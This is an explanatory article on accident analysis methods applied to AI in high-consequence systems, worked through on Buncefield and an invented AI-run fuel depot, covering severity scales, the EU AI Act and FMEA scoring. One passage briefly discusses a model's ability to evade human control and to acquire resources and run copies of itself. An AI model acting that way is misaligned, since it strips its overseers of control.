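# Accident analysis for AI failures in high-consequence systems

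## What accident analysis studies and how it explains accidents

Accident analysis is the set of methods engineers and investigators use to find out how a system of people, organisations and machines could cause serious harm, or how it did. The methods are well established in aviation, nuclear power, the process industries and medicine. People in these fields work with high-consequence systems, whose failure can kill, destroy costly assets or do lasting damage to the environment. More recently, analysts have begun to apply the same methods to systems that contain artificial intelligence (AI).

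Accident analysis has to explain accidents in which every component, including the software, does its job. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) describes a small one at a chemical plant in England, taken from the safety engineer Trevor Kletz. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a batch reactor and the flow of water to a condenser that cooled the reaction. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave every controlled variable as it was and sound an alarm. On one occasion the computer received a signal that the oil in a gearbox was low, and it responded as specified. But catalyst had already gone into the reactor, and the computer had only just begun to increase the flow of cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into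 the atmosphere.

A loss is an outcome that those responsible for a system, or those affected by it, regard as unacceptable, in this case the release. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under unfavourable conditions, such as a reactor with catalyst in it and too little cooling. The plant's designers cannot control the wind or who is standing downwind, but they can decide whether the reactor may ever enter that state. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter that applies Leveson's work to AI, Dobbe (2022) explains that hazards are defined this narrowly so that designers can remove them by design.

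An accident is an unplanned event that results in a loss. A near miss is an event that could have become an accident but did not, as this one would have been if an operator had opened the cooling water by hand in time. A barrier is anything, technical or human, meant to stop a hazard from becoming a loss or to limit the loss. The alarm was a barrier only if somebody acted on it. The relief valve was also a barrier, because it protects a vessel from bursting by letting its contents out, but in this case it was also the route of the release. A sociotechnical system is the people, organisations, rules and machines that together produce an outcome, analysed as one system. At the English plant, this includes whoever wrote the rule about freezing the controls.

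Hazard analysis looks for such paths to harm before anything has happened, and investigation reconstructs the path after an accident or near miss. *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods*, a survey by Hollnagel and Speziali (2008) for the Swedish nuclear regulator, calls investigation and risk assessment "two sides of the same coin", since both consider the same events, one after they happen and the other before. It also distinguishes a method, which prescribes the steps of the work, from an accident model, which is the set of beliefs about how accidents happen that the method uses. Investigators and hazard analysts share the models. Leveson points out that the model influences which data people collect and which factors they call causes. Someone who believes that accidents come from broken parts, for example, will search the English plant for a broken part and find none.

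### Chains of events

Most accident models describe a sequence in which each event causes the next. The analyst looks for the component that failed or the person who erred, and then for a way to break the sequence. This can be done by removing an event or by making harm depend on several events coinciding, for instance by adding a back-up pump. The classic engineering methods are based on this idea. Failure mode and effects analysis starts from the ways a component can fail and follows the effects forward, while a fault tree starts from the accident and works back. Hollnagel and Speziali date the first method to the American military in 1949 and the second to a 1961 study of the Minuteman missile's launch controls. The approach works for burst pipes and seized pumps, and Leveson accepts that it works for relatively simple systems.

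The weakness of explaining an accident as a chain of events is that much depends on the analyst's choices. There is always an earlier event, so the "root cause" is wherever the analyst stopped, and an analyst who wants someone to blame tends to stop at a person. The analyst also chooses how to explain the links between events. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia. The pilot had asked for clearance to approach by way of a beacon called Rozo and had then typed "R" into the flight management computer. That letter selected another beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned toward mountains. Nobody disputes that the pilot made the request and then typed "R", but Leveson lists seven explanations of what connects the two events, including that the pilot did not verify the new course, that the printed chart used "R" for Rozo but the computer did not, that the airline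 had not warned its crews about duplicate identifiers, and that no international standard governed navigation databases. Each explanation is logically sufficient, and each calls for a different repair.

The chain of events at the English reactor is easy to write down, but it contains no failure to prevent. Leveson criticizes fault trees that include a box marked "Software Fails". Two decades later, *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) attributes most software-related losses to requirements that rest on a wrong assumption about the controlled process or fail to cover one of its states. The rule at the English plant was based on the assumption that leaving the controls unchanged is safe, which is false for a reactor that is still heating up.

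### Latent conditions

The British psychologist James Reason looked further back in time for the causes of accidents. He argued that an error at the controls does its damage in combination with latent conditions, which are weaknesses in design, management or regulation that exist long before the accident. He illustrated this with a stack of Swiss cheese. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes each slice as a layer of safety and each hole as a weak point. The holes move and change shape, and an accident happens when they line up. Hollnagel and Speziali credit Reason's 1997 book on organisational accidents with much of the later attention to organisations.

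An analyst who follows Reason asks why each barrier was weak on the day of the accident and how long it had been weak. The standard case is Bhopal, India, where a toxic release from a Union Carbide plant in December 1984 caused what Leveson calls the worst industrial accident in history. An account of the accident as a chain of events could begin with a maintenance worker who left out a disk while washing pipes. But the company and its Indian subsidiary, under pressure to cut costs, had already eliminated refrigeration, postponed maintenance and reduced the workforce, and a similar but milder leak had occurred the year before. Leveson argues that with the plant in that condition, something else would have set off an accident even if the disk had been in place.

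The Swiss cheese model has limits. Williams and Yampolskiy report an objection from work by Shrivastava and colleagues that knowing the holes must eventually line up is of little practical use if this would happen only after the system's working life. Drifting holes also make accidents look like bad luck, but luck played only a small part at Bhopal, where the same cost pressure had opened several holes together.

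### Inadequate control

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen starts from that shared pressure. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) attributes injury, pollution and lost investment alike to loss of control over a physical process. Several levels of society share that control. Legislators pass laws, regulators and industry associations turn the laws into rules, companies adapt the rules to their own plant, managers plan the work, and staff act on the process itself. Instructions pass down these levels, and information should pass back up. Technology changes faster than management, and management changes faster than legislation.

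Rasmussen then explains why safe systems decay. Rules leave people some freedom in how they do their work, and people use it to save effort while managers press them to save money. Both pressures push practice toward the boundary of what is safe. Overlapping defences hide this movement because breaching one of them has no visible effect. How far one person can safely go comes to depend on which defences people in other departments have already breached. His example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. A shipyard had installed new equipment that added weight, trucks came aboard overloaded, passenger numbers exceeded the limit, and operations managers had moved the ship to the Zeebrugge route and put its crew under time pressure. Each of these decisions made sense to whoever made it, but no one was in a position to see all of them.

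Leveson extends the idea to the machinery and its design. Leveson's model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats accidents as the result of inadequately enforced constraints on how the system may behave. The person or program enforcing a constraint acts on a model of the state of the process and needs feedback to keep that model accurate. So the analyst asks which constraint was violated, who or what at each level should have enforced it, and what information they had. At the English plant, the constraint was that catalyst must never react without enough cooling. The rule for faults omitted this constraint, so the analyst would next ask who approved the rule and what they knew about the reaction. Analysts have since turned Leveson's ideas into procedures for hazard analysis (STPA) and accident investigation (CAST), and Rasmussen's into AcciMap.

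The control view still treats component failures as one kind of cause. Leveson now sorts causes into three levels: the events, the conditions that directly produced them (a badly designed valve, an operator who missed something), and systemic factors such as production pressure or poor feedback from operations. The events are usually specific to one accident while the systemic factors recur across an industry, and she expects the largest gains from correcting those factors. Her argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited, and she writes that scientific comparisons with the older tools are only beginning.

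### Are some accidents inevitable?

All three families of model assume that an analyst who finds the path to harm can do something about it. The American sociologist Charles Perrow doubted this for some systems. He developed what became normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) sets out the theory's two dimensions. A system is interactively complex when its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. It is tightly coupled when a change in one part rapidly changes others. Perrow held that in a system with both properties, small failures will eventually combine and get beyond the operators' control, whatever precautions they take. He advised against building such systems where the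 consequences of an accident would be extreme. In his view, more safety equipment makes matters worse because it adds complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

Researchers who study what they call high-reliability organisations answered with counterexamples. Aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, electricity grids and fire-fighting teams do dangerous work with few accidents. The researchers attribute this to agreement that safety comes first, a strong common culture that lets people on the spot make decisions, constant learning from near misses, and redundancy.

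Dulac and colleagues reject both positions. They argue that the counterexamples are loosely coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake, and in peacetime a carrier can delay a landing or divert the aircraft. The researchers who offered these counterexamples wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", which rules out complexity in Perrow's sense. The Space Shuttle, by contrast, had somewhat over 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, and at any given time it flew with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems.

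Leveson and her colleagues object that Perrow considers redundancy as the only remedy. Designers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one or loosen the coupling, and both tend to make a system simpler. Leveson has a stake in this dispute because her own model is the proposed alternative, but the objection about redundancy holds without it. The part of Perrow's argument that survives is the need to ask what new interactions each proposed barrier will introduce.

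### Components, systems and AI

An engineer can state how reliable a valve is, meaning how likely it is to meet its specification over time. But Leveson argues that no one can say whether the valve is safe without knowing the plant around it. A benchmark score for an AI model is like a reliability figure, because it measures performance on a fixed set of tasks and doesn't account for who will rely on the output or what happens when the output is wrong.

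Dobbe therefore counts the people and institutions around an AI component as parts of the AI system. His example is the fatal crash of a Tesla in Florida in May 2016, when the car, running on Autopilot, drove into a truck crossing the highway. American investigators found that the automation was not designed to identify a truck crossing its path and could not do so. They also found that its design let drivers disengage from driving for long periods. Testing the system on the scenes it was built to handle would have revealed neither fact.

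*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent version of the argument. Its title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on the car industry, and AUC, the area under the curve, is a common score for classifiers. The paper starts from accidents like the one at the English plant, where components behave to specification and harm arises from their interaction. Benchmarks for fairness, safety or alignment (how far a model's behaviour matches what people want of it) and tests of robustness measure properties of a component. They are part of responsible design, but they cannot establish that the deployed system is safe. This is also true when the component is a single large general-purpose model, because it combines many functions, inputs and human choices. Better performance can even do harm, as when a more accurate classifier makes a surveillance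 system more effective.

From past disasters Kroll and colleagues draw six lessons that they think AI developers have not learned:

- Organisations underestimate risk.
- Incentives reward growth and release over safety.
- Permanent rush eats up safety margins.
- Staff hide bad news.
- Safe components do not make a safe system.
- Designers push responsibility down onto operators and users.

One AI case is a model that American health services used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers worried about bias, but they used past spending as a measure of medical need. Black patients spend less on care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated how ill they were.

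The choice of cases is the main weakness, because nearly all of them ended badly. They show that rush and silence often precede disaster, but not how often organisations rush and keep silent without a disaster following. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether STAMP will work for AI, in part because developers specify such systems largely through examples rather than explicit procedures.

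They also reject questions about risk "from AI" as such and about disasters that hypothetical future systems might cause, especially where this framing draws attention away from how risk arises in particular systems already in use. Their objection is partly about method, since an analysis needs a described system and a defined loss, and partly about priorities, since they want "AI safety" to mean the harms that now fall mostly on marginalised groups. The point about method does not exclude the loss of human control over advanced AI, because a laboratory that runs a capable model with access to the laboratory's computers is also a particular system, with staff, permissions and supervisors.

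Williams and Yampolskiy combine Perrow's theory and the high-reliability research with concerns about more intelligent systems. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call the safety of a product in its setting "downstream" and the safety of the most capable general models "upstream". Their upstream concerns include a model's ability to evade human control. They ask whether the concept of common-mode failures, in which several systems fail in the same way at the same time, could help assess the strength of the safeguards around such models. They also reinterpret one of Google DeepMind's warning thresholds, a model's ability to acquire resources and run more copies of itself. They argue that this ability is not a hazard in the older vocabulary, though it could be a common cause of many harms. It could also be harmless apart from the computing costs, for example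 if the copies only generated pictures of cats, so a downstream assessment of it depends on knowing the application.

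## Setting the boundary and rating harm to people, assets and environment

Before assessing an AI system, the analyst draws a boundary around it and the parts of its setting that the analysis will include. The analyst then lists the losses that could occur and rates the severity of each, meaning how bad it would be regardless of how likely it is. Mistakes at this stage are hard to fix because nobody looks for the causes of a loss that is not on the list.

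The example from here on is an invented fuel depot. Petrol and diesel arrive by pipeline in batches, and a pump at the depot moves each batch into a storage tank at an illustrative 10,000 litres a minute. An AI agent reads the delivery schedule and the level gauge on each tank, chooses a tank, starts the pump, and stops it when the tank reaches its target level. An operator watches the gauge readings and the agent's plan on a screen and can stop the pump by hand. Each tank also has an independent high-level switch near the top, a separate sensor that trips the pump (shuts it off automatically) regardless of what the agent and the operator are doing. A concrete wall around the tanks, called a bund, should hold any fuel that spills.

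### The Buncefield explosion

The Buncefield depot at Hemel Hempstead, England, had much the same arrangement in 2005, with human supervisors where the invented depot has an agent. The official account of the causes is *Buncefield*, a report by the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Competent Authority, in which Britain's safety and environment regulators act together. On the evening of 10 December, petrol began to flow into Tank 912. At 03:05 the next morning the level gauge stuck, so the reading on the screen stopped rising while the tank kept filling. Three alarms stayed silent because they depended on that reading. The high-level switch should then have closed the valves, but it failed because there was no padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The firm that installed the switch apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering.

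Petrol began to spill from the roof vents at 05:37. By 06:01, when someone pressed the fire alarm, more than 250,000 litres had escaped and a vapour cloud about 360 metres across had spread beyond the site. The alarm started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud.

The Buncefield explosion injured more than 40 people and killed nobody. The fire burned for five days and spread to 23 large tanks. The Environment Agency's *Buncefield* (2025) put the cost at over £1 billion, the most for any UK industrial accident. Fuel and firefighting foam leaked out of the bunds and soaked into the chalk below, an aquifer that supplies drinking water. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board reported that the accident was formally declared a "Major Accident to the Environment" because of this contamination. Clean-up has cost tens of millions of pounds, and twenty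 years later the operator still monitors the groundwater, partly because the foam contained PFAS, a family of persistent chemicals.

### Where to draw the boundary

Suppose the managers of the invented depot draw the boundary around the AI model alone. The only harm they can then name is a wrong output, such as a stop command that comes too late for the gauge reading. They replay a year of past transfers, find that the agent gives the right command in 99.9% of them, and conclude that it is safe. Then a gauge sticks at 70%. The agent compares this with its target of 90% and keeps the pump running, which is the correct output for that input. The tank overflows, and the agent's test score is as good as before. (All three percentages are illustrative.)

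Most of what went wrong at Buncefield would have been outside such a boundary. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, and the maintenance contractor never established why. The supervisors had one screen, which could fully display only one tank at a time, and on the night of the accident the window for Tank 912 was behind all or most of the others. Staff at another site controlled the pipeline that was filling the tank. Shortly before the explosion, its flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors knowing. The screen also showed a red emergency stop button, and some of the supervisors did not know that it had never been connected. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, nobody had carried out a risk assessment of the control room.

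The boundary at the invented depot therefore has to include the gauges, the switch, the operator and the screen. It also has to include the contractor who tests the switch, the supplier whose instructions the contractor follows, the pipeline company, and the AI company that can update the agent. The bund, the drains and the firefighting equipment should be included because they affect how bad a spill becomes. At Buncefield, some of the polluted liquid escaped through drains that the site operators had not identified. Two of the barriers also added to the harm, since the firewater pump probably supplied the spark and the foam polluted the groundwater.

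A workable rule for setting the boundary is to include any person, organisation or device whose behaviour can affect whether a loss happens or how bad it is, provided that the people who will act on the analysis can change that behaviour or press someone else to change it. The weather fails this test, so the analyst treats it as part of the surroundings and records any assumptions about it, because a wrong one could lead them to miss a hazard. The vapour at Buncefield collected in windless conditions, so an analyst who had assumed a steady breeze would have missed the explosion.

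### Severity scales

The US military's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, has four severity categories. A consequence fits a category if it meets any one of that category's descriptions, and it is rated at the most severe category it fits.

| Category | Injury or illness | Environmental damage | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible | $10 million or more |
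| 2. Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Significant but reversible | $1 million to under $10 million |
| 3. Marginal | One or more lost working days | Moderate and reversible | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| 4. Negligible | No lost working day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

Analysts rate severity before they discuss likelihood because people easily confuse the two. An engineer who trusts the high-level switch may call an overflow minor when they mean that a serious overflow is unlikely. Analysts should assume that the barriers have failed and rate the worst consequence that could credibly follow. They then combine severity and likelihood in a risk matrix.

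The worst credible consequence of an accident can be more severe than its actual outcome. Nobody died at Buncefield, so on injuries alone the outcome might count only as critical. But the COMAH Competent Authority notes that the explosion came early on a Sunday, when the industrial estate next door was relatively quiet. The same explosion on a weekday could have killed people, so an analyst should put the accident in the top category.

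Even a careful rating is limited by what people know about the physics. *Buncefield Explosion Mechanism Phase 1 (Volumes 1 and 2)*, published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, states that no hazard assessment of the depot before the accident would have anticipated so severe an explosion. The military scale would not have revealed this error, because it already rates an ordinary tank fire that kills one person as catastrophic.

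Oil and gas companies often use a finer scale, with levels from 0 to 5 and columns for people, assets, environment and reputation. In the example matrix in ISO 17776, the international standard for offshore installations, the people column goes from no injury through slight, minor and major injury to a single death at level 4 and several deaths at level 5. Level 5 also means "extensive damage" to assets and a "massive effect" on the environment. An analyst who foresaw a fire that might kill one worker, but not an explosion that reached the neighbours, would have rated the accident one level too low.

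### A death and a sum of money in one row

Both scales place different kinds of harm side by side. *AI and Process Safety Ethics*, an essay for safety engineers, describes a typical matrix from the process industries in which the top row pairs "fatality or multiple serious injuries" with an annual loss of $10 million or more. The essay concludes that the matrix prices a human life at $10 million. It traces such figures to government cost-benefit analysis, matrices copied from other companies, past legal settlements, and the wish for a number high enough to look serious but not so high that closing the plant would be the only rational response.

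The row sets an order of priority rather than a price, because it has no upper limit. A $1 billion loss belongs in it, and so does an accident that kills fifty people. The matrix doesn't help a manager with money for one repair choose between preventing the death and preventing the $10 million loss. Treating the two as equal priorities is still a value judgement, and the essay is right that teams rarely discuss it. The foreword to *MIL-STD-882E* includes the increase in dollar values in a list of changes. The threshold for a catastrophic loss rose from $1 million in the previous edition to $10 million, while the threshold for deaths stayed at one.

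The essay predicts that AI will bring such judgements into the open, because automated systems need explicit weights and limits. This is true of an optimiser with a written objective function. But an agent built on a language model can work from an instruction such as "avoid delay charges and never overfill a tank", with no written rule for how to act when the two conflict. Staff at Buncefield faced this kind of pressure, as they understood that two of the three pipelines had priority because the site operator might have to pay a penalty if those deliveries slowed or stopped.

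Managers can make the judgement visible by reporting the rating for each column instead of only the worst one, and by recording who chose the thresholds. They can also follow the essay's distinction between hard limits, which nobody may trade away, and soft ones. At the invented depot, the maximum level in a tank would be a hard limit, and the cost of a delay would be a soft one.

### The legal definition and CSET's framework

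The EU's AI Act has one threshold instead of a scale. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the act's definitions, gives the test in point 49. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
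- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July 2026, kept this definition but changed the rules on what counts as a safety component. An AI system counts if its failure would endanger health and safety, but not if it serves only efficiency or automation and has no bearing on safety. The depot's agent would therefore seem to qualify even if its maker sold it purely as a scheduling tool, though whether it is legally high-risk depends on other conditions.

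The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published for comment in September 2025, explains what "serious" means. Harm to health can be serious if it puts someone in hospital. Damage to property is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and the damage should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. This threshold scales with the price of the property, whereas the military scale uses fixed sums. For the environment, the draft points to the extent of the damage, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, and the prior condition of the place.

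An accident like Buncefield would meet the act's test for harm on several counts, but the test for cause is harder to apply. The draft describes a malfunction as a function that does not perform as intended, or performance below what the provider stated, and an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. An agent that keeps filling a tank because the gauge is stuck arguably fits neither description. The draft would also exclude incidents caused by unexpected user errors, while an accident analyst treats an operator's foreseeable mistake as part of the system. Near misses fall outside the definition too, because they cause no harm. The definition sets out what the authorities want companies to report (a later section covers this duty), but it is too narrow to serve as a list of losses.

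The AI harm framework from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, sorts harms but does not rank them by severity. The user identifies the AI system, the affected entity, the harm, and the link between the system's behaviour and the harm. The entity can be a person, a company, a place or the natural environment, so asking who or what is affected is a good way to find losses that a team has overlooked.

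CSET also grades how real a harm is:

- An occurred harm has already happened.
- A probable harm threatens identifiable entities because a system in use has a known weakness.
- An implied harm has evidence behind it, but nobody can say that a particular entity is in imminent danger.
- A speculative harm depends on systems, capabilities or conditions that do not exist yet.

These grades do not measure probability, though they are easily mistaken for it. Before the depot switches its agent on, an overflow caused by the agent can be graded "implied" at most. Once the agent is running and somebody knows that the gauge sticks, the same overflow is "probable" in CSET's terms, even if it is expected only once in a thousand years.

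### Harms that fit badly

Severity scales from engineering work best for sudden physical accidents. They handle poorly an example from CSET, in which the Dutch tax authority used a risk model that wrongly flagged thousands of families as childcare benefit cheats. The families lost their payments and many fell into debt. The model also treated a second nationality as a high-risk factor, so it flagged immigrant families disproportionately. On the military scale, a single family's debt would probably be rated negligible, because it would be under $100,000, but the combined debts of thousands of families would reach the upper categories. The scale has no column for discrimination, so that harm would not affect the rating however many families suffered it.

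When harm builds up slowly or is spread over many people, an analyst can rate the total over a stated period and population instead of rating each event. The process industry's matrix already does this in its economic column, which is annual. The analyst has to choose the period and population before seeing the result, because almost any harm looks small over a short enough period or a small enough population.

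Another option is to add categories. Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, sort consequences by type (physical, mental, emotional, financial, social or cultural) and by whether they affect individuals, corporations or communities. They class the erratic hours that shift-scheduling software gave Starbucks workers as physical and financial harm to individuals and cultural harm to the company. A depot's matrix would leave out most of these harms. But their grid does not rank harms, and it could record a polluted aquifer only through its effects on people and their money.

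The European Commission's draft proposal is to count only breaches of fundamental rights that interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale, so that minor reports do not overwhelm the authorities. A hazard analysis should also cover breaches that affect few people, because one wrongful accusation can ruin a person. It is usually better to treat a right as a hard limit on the design than to rate the harm, because people are more likely to trade a rated harm against money. However, a hard limit does not help in choosing between two designs that might both break it.

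### The losses at the invented depot

The table applies the military categories to the invented depot. The consequences of an overflow are based on those at Buncefield, and the analyst assumes that the barriers fail.

| | Loss | Basis for the rating | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | People on or near the site are killed or injured | More than 40 injured at Buncefield, at a quiet hour | Catastrophic |
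| L2 | Fuel and foam pollute the groundwater | Pollutants entered a drinking-water aquifer; monitoring continues after 20 years | Catastrophic |
| L3 | Fire or explosion destroys the depot and nearby property | 23 large tanks burned; total cost above £1 billion | Catastrophic |
| L4 | Customers lose their fuel supply while the depot is closed | $5 million (illustrative) | Critical |
| L5 | Repeated small spills pollute the soil | Reversible; $500,000 in total over ten years (illustrative) | Marginal |
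| L6 | The agent sends petrol into a diesel tank and spoils the batch | Found before sale; $300,000 (illustrative) | Marginal |
| L7 | The agent stops a transfer too early and the depot pays for the delay | $20,000 each time (illustrative) | Negligible |
| L8 | Managers punish operators on the evidence of the agent's logs alone | Concerns workers' rights | Hard limit, no rating |

L2 is the least certain rating. The pollution at Buncefield had not affected drinking water when the regulators wrote their report, and the clean-up uses pumps and carbon filters, so an analyst could call the damage reversible and rate it critical. But the Environment Agency still describes the PFAS as a challenge after two decades. It is safer to choose the worse category if nobody can say when the water will be clean.

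L7 has the lowest rating, but it is likely to occur far more often than L1 to L3. Managers who judge the agent by its monthly costs will see delay charges but no explosions, and will be tempted to let it fill the tanks a little higher. The depot should therefore set the maximum level before the agent goes into service, and should not let the agent or the people who pay the delay charges change it.

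## Listing failure modes and scoring them

Once the depot has listed its losses, it can use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to look for their possible causes one part at a time. A failure mode is a specific way a component or step departs from what it should do, such as a valve that sticks open or a command that arrives late. A team whose members know different parts of the system lists each failure mode in a table row, traces its effects, and scores it so that the worst ones get attention first.

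### How to fill in a row

Anackovski, Kuzmanov and Pasic (2021), in *Action Priority in new FMEA as factor for Resources Management*, describe the procedure that car makers and their suppliers use. Column by column, it goes roughly like this:

1. Write down each function of the part, for example "stop the pump when the tank reaches its target level".
2. Write down each way in which that function could go wrong.
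3. Trace the effects and score the severity of the worst one from 1 to 10. A 10 means danger to life.
4. Find the cause and score its occurrence, meaning how often it is likely to happen. A 10 means very often.
5. List the checks that already exist and score detection. A 10 means that the checks will probably miss the failure.
6. Multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number, which can be anything from 1 to 1,000.
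7. Decide what to change, give each change an owner and a date, and check afterwards that it worked.

Step 2 depends on the team's imagination. The process industries often use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) for this step because it prompts people to consider departures they would otherwise miss. The team takes one section of the plant, states what should happen there, and applies a fixed list of guide words to that intention, such as "no", "more", "less", "late" and "other than". At the depot, "no" applied to the stop command suggests a lost network connection, and "late" suggests a command that arrives after the tank is full. "More" applied to flow suggests a pump running too fast, and "other than" suggests fuel going into a different tank. For each departure that makes sense, the team looks for causes, consequences and existing safeguards. The two methods combine easily, and *Open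 Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the international standard on risk assessment techniques, IEC 31010, includes both.

### Five rows for the fuel depot

The guide words work for an AI agent's commands, but they give little help in identifying how a learned component can fail. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, offer a catalogue of such failures called AI-FMEA. It lists failure modes such as overconfidence, drift away from the training conditions, and unsafe actions caused by a mistaken target, with typical causes, warning signs and controls for each. The catalogue has no scores, and their case studies test statistical models rather than the catalogue itself, so it is best used as a list of failure modes to consider.

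The table below lists one ordinary failure and four typical of learned systems. All scores are illustrative. S, O and D stand for severity, occurrence and detection.

| Function | Failure mode and cause | Worst effect | Existing check | S | O | D | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the pump | The network connection drops and the stop command never arrives | Overflow and explosion | High-level switch | 10 | 5 | 2 | 100 |
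| Track the level | The gauge signal drops out, and the agent guesses the level and reports the guess with full confidence | Overflow and explosion | High-level switch | 10 | 4 | 2 | 80 |
| Read the gauge | A new gauge reports empty space instead of fuel, which the training data never included, so a nearly full tank looks nearly empty | Overflow and explosion | High-level switch | 10 | 3 | 2 | 60 |
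| Choose a tank | The agent sends a correct start command to the wrong tank, which is almost full | Overflow and explosion | High-level switch | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Change tanks between batches | After a model update, the agent changes tanks late and petrol enters a diesel tank | Spoiled batch | Operator watching the screen | 4 | 5 | 5 | 100 |

None of the four learned failures would trigger an ordinary fault alarm. When the agent picks the wrong tank, it still monitors the gauge on the intended one. That level doesn't rise, so the agent keeps the pump running. A separate program could check the tank number in each command against the delivery order before any valve opens. Pan and colleagues recommend this kind of independent gate for unsafe actions. To catch failures caused by a model update, the depot could run the same test transfers on every new version. Pan and colleagues also warn that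 evidence about an AI system expires when its model, data or tools change, so an FMEA of last month's agent may already be out of date.

Teams often argue about whether an event such as a model update is a cause or a failure mode. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, explains that this depends on where in the chain of failures one looks. The AI company would list the change in the model's behaviour as the failure mode and the untested update as its cause, while the depot would list the late change of tanks as the failure mode and the update as its cause. Either is fine as long as the table uses one level throughout.

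Occurrence is the hardest score to defend for a learned component. An engineer can look up many years of records on how often a type of valve sticks, but no such records exist for an agent that changed last week. Pan and colleagues point out that incident reports seldom record how much the system was used, so they don't help much either. For illustration, three transfers into the wrong tank would be a 1% failure rate over 300 transfers but 0.01% over 30,000. The depot should therefore log every transfer from the first day, including the uneventful ones.

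A different weakness is that all four overflow rows get a detection score of 2 because the team trusts the high-level switch. If an inspector found the switch in the same condition as the one at Buncefield, the detection score might go from 2 to 7 in all four rows, which would raise the priority number for the wrong-tank row from 40 to 140.

### Why the priority number misleads

In the depot's table, the wrong-tank failure, which could kill people, scores 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, while a failure that spoils some diesel scores 4 × 5 × 5 = 100. A team that works down the list from the top will deal with the diesel first, and if it acts only on scores of 100 or more, as some customers in the car industry require, it will never deal with the wrong-tank failure.

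One problem is that the formula gives the three scores equal weight, so a high chance of detecting a failure can offset the fact that it could kill someone. Multiplying the scores is also unsound. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, examined FMEAs that two teams had carried out in English hospitals on the use of two antibiotics. They point out that the scores are ordinal, meaning that they rank things without fixing the distances between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product of three such scores has no clear meaning. On the hospitals' occurrence scale, a 5 stood for one failure every six months and a 9 for one every three or four days. Moving from 5 to 9 multiplies the priority number by 1.8, though the failure is roughly fifty times as frequent.

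The results are also much coarser than a scale of 1 to 1,000 suggests. Shebl and colleagues note that only 120 different values are possible, and that some, such as 60, result from 24 different combinations of scores. A change of one point can have very different effects. A severity of 3 with other scores of 8 and 8 gives the same product as a severity of 8 with other scores of 3 and 8, but one extra point of severity adds 64 in the first case and 24 in the second.

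*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an AI company's framework that uses the same arithmetic, multiplying likelihood, severity and observability into a score between 1 and 64. That range would fit three scales of 1 to 4. On such scales, a hazard with a 2 on every scale gets 8, twice the score of a hazard with the worst possible severity and a 1 on the other two.

### Action priority

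In 2019 the American and German car industry associations, AIAG and VDA, published a joint handbook that replaces the priority number with a look-up table. The team scores severity, occurrence and detection as before, then reads off an action priority of High, Medium or Low. The table gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, and least to detection. SAE International (2021) has since introduced the method into its own FMEA standard. For failures with a severity of 9 or 10, the priorities are:

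| Occurrence | Detection 1 | Detection 2–4 | Detection 5–6 | Detection 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–10 | High | High | High | High |
| 4–5 | Medium | High | High | High |
| 2–3 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

High priority means the team must either improve the controls or write down why the present ones are adequate. Medium means it should do so, and Low means it could. Anackovski and colleagues stress that these are priorities for action rather than levels of risk. In its corrections to the handbook, AIAG (2020) confirms that a row keeps its priority if nobody takes action.

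The new table fixes some of the old mistakes. Barsalou compares a failure scored 10, 6, 2 with one scored 2, 6, 10. Both have a priority number of 120, but the one that threatens life comes out High and the one that customers barely notice comes out Low. At the depot, the lost stop command and the spoiled diesel both have a priority number of 100, but the table rates the first High and the second Low.

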